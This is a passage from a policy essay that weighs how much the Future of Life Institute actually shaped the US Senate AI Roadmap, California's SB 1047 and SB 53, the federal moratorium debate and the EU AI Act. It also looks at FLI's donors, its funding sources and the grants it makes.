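The Senate AI Working Group took its spending target of $32 billion a year from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The commission published its final report in 2021, two years before the Pause letter. Tegmark welcomed the Roadmap as a step towards legislation to "rein in the AI arms race", though its largest request was for money to help the United States compete. FLI may have helped persuade the senators to mention the risks of AGI, but several other forum guests had made the same argument.

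FLI has a better claim to have influenced SB 1047. A California Senate committee cited FLI's proposal when it suggested mandatory audits, and the Assembly then required them. FLI also helped fund the coalition. According to its 2024 annual report, FLI approved a $250,000 grant that year for the general costs of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. A general support grant to another charity doesn't usually count as lobbying by the giver. FLI doesn't say which month it approved the grant, so the money may have come too late for SB 1047 and helped Encode with SB 53 instead.

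Wiener would still have introduced SB 1047 without FLI, and he had three other organisations behind it. The bill passed both houses by margins too wide for FLI's support to have decided either vote, and FLI's September appeal to Newsom failed. FLI probably changed at most one section of the bill, which never became law.

FLI's direct effect on SB 53 was smaller still. It was one of dozens of supporters, and Wiener based the bill on the work of Newsom's expert group. FLI may also have had an indirect effect, because Newsom appointed that group in response to SB 1047. But it can claim no larger share of the credit for that than for SB 1047, apart from whatever its grant to Encode added. In the annual report, FLI said it was "only a matter of time" before efforts like SB 1047 succeeded. That prediction was right, but SB 53 left out the audits that FLI had helped put into SB 1047.

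FLI also claimed some credit for stopping the Moratorium. According to the 2024 annual report, its Campaign to Ban Deepfakes was "instrumental" in supporting the "federal preemption debates in the U.S. Senate". Those debates took place in 2025, so FLI was crediting its work in 2024 with a result from the following year. The claim has some basis, since Marsha Blackburn turned against the Moratorium partly to protect people from digital copies of their voices and faces. However, she was defending her own state's law, and Tennessee's musicians could make the case for it to her without FLI's help. The Republican governors and state attorneys general who opposed the Moratorium had more influence with Senate Republicans than any AI safety group, so it would very probably have failed without FLI.

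The best reason for caution is that Van Beek once worked for John Thune, who as majority leader could have tried to restore the ban after the vote to remove it. No filing would show whether Van Beek changed anything in a private conversation with Thune's office. But he told reporters that the ban's survival had surprised him, which doesn't suggest he had much inside information.

The Pause letter may have had more effect than any of this lobbying, because it gave legislators something to cite. Both California committees quoted it. Without the letter, the committees could have relied on the 2023 statement about extinction risk, which was harder for the industry to dismiss because industry leaders had signed it.

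FLI did better in Brussels than in Congress. Its 2023 annual report said it had "helped shape important legislation in both Europe and the US". Congress passed no general AI law that year, so the claim about the US is doubtful, but outside reporting supports the claim about Europe. According to a summary by NEWS.am, Politico reported that FLI had influenced some of the most contested parts of the AI Act and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. European lawmakers had already committed to passing a law, so a group with legal and technical staff could affect its details. American legislators were mostly still deciding whether to pass anything, so expert help with drafting was less useful to them.

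### Do wealthy donors have too much influence?

The same Politico report described FLI as a lobby that Elon Musk had backed, with links to a controversial ideology popular among technology billionaires. By this, FLI's critics usually mean effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and especially the part of it that gives great weight to preventing human extinction. They worried that FLI would draw attention away from more pressing threats to unlikely ones. They also worry that a few donors' estimates of a distant danger could determine how legislators use their limited time.

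FLI has partly answered this on its finances page, where it says it accepts no money from large technology companies, companies trying to build AGI, or governments. It says it would refuse donations from Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI, for example, though it acknowledges that Musk paid for its first grants. It also says Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, is one of FLI's five directors and is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

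Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This is a conflict of interest, because many of the rules FLI supports would apply to Anthropic and its competitors. It isn't clear whether his investment would lead him to favor or oppose strict rules. FLI's licensing plan would have burdened Anthropic heavily, but strict rules could also protect an established company from new rivals.

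In 2025 FLI received $45.2 million, 99% of its income, from the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity with FLI's Executive Director on its board. FLI therefore doesn't need to please outside donors, but the drawback is that none can hold it to account by withdrawing support. This reliance on a related charity is hard to see from FLI's public statements. Its annual report put its 2024 income at "about $85,000", while its tax return for the same year shows $21.3 million. The annual report probably left out transfers from related organisations, but someone who read only that report would get the wrong idea of where FLI's money came from.

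FLI's grants raise a harder question than its lobbying, because a legislator who hears similar warnings from a think tank, a youth group and a newspaper may not know that FLI has helped pay for all three. In April 2023 FLI endorsed Anton Korinek's proposal for a national AI agency, and in 2024 it gave the University of Virginia $109,564 for his research on the economics of advanced AI. The endorsement came first, so FLI did not pay for the proposal. It also gave $150,000 to Tarbell for grants to journalists, on subjects that could include lobbying by AI companies, and $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists for work on AI and global risks. Each grant is defensible, and FLI published all of them.

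FLI's defenders reply that the industry spends far more. This is true of lobbying and elections. The gap in spending, and how little of FLI's programme became law, make it implausible that FLI controls American AI policy. But the gap is a weaker answer to the charge of undue influence, because two wealthy interests can both have more say than ordinary voters. A better reply is that the bills FLI supported were close to what most voters told pollsters they wanted, and that FLI has no product to sell. FLI could strengthen this defence by publishing what it spends on American legislation each year and listing the groups it funds that lobby on the same bills.
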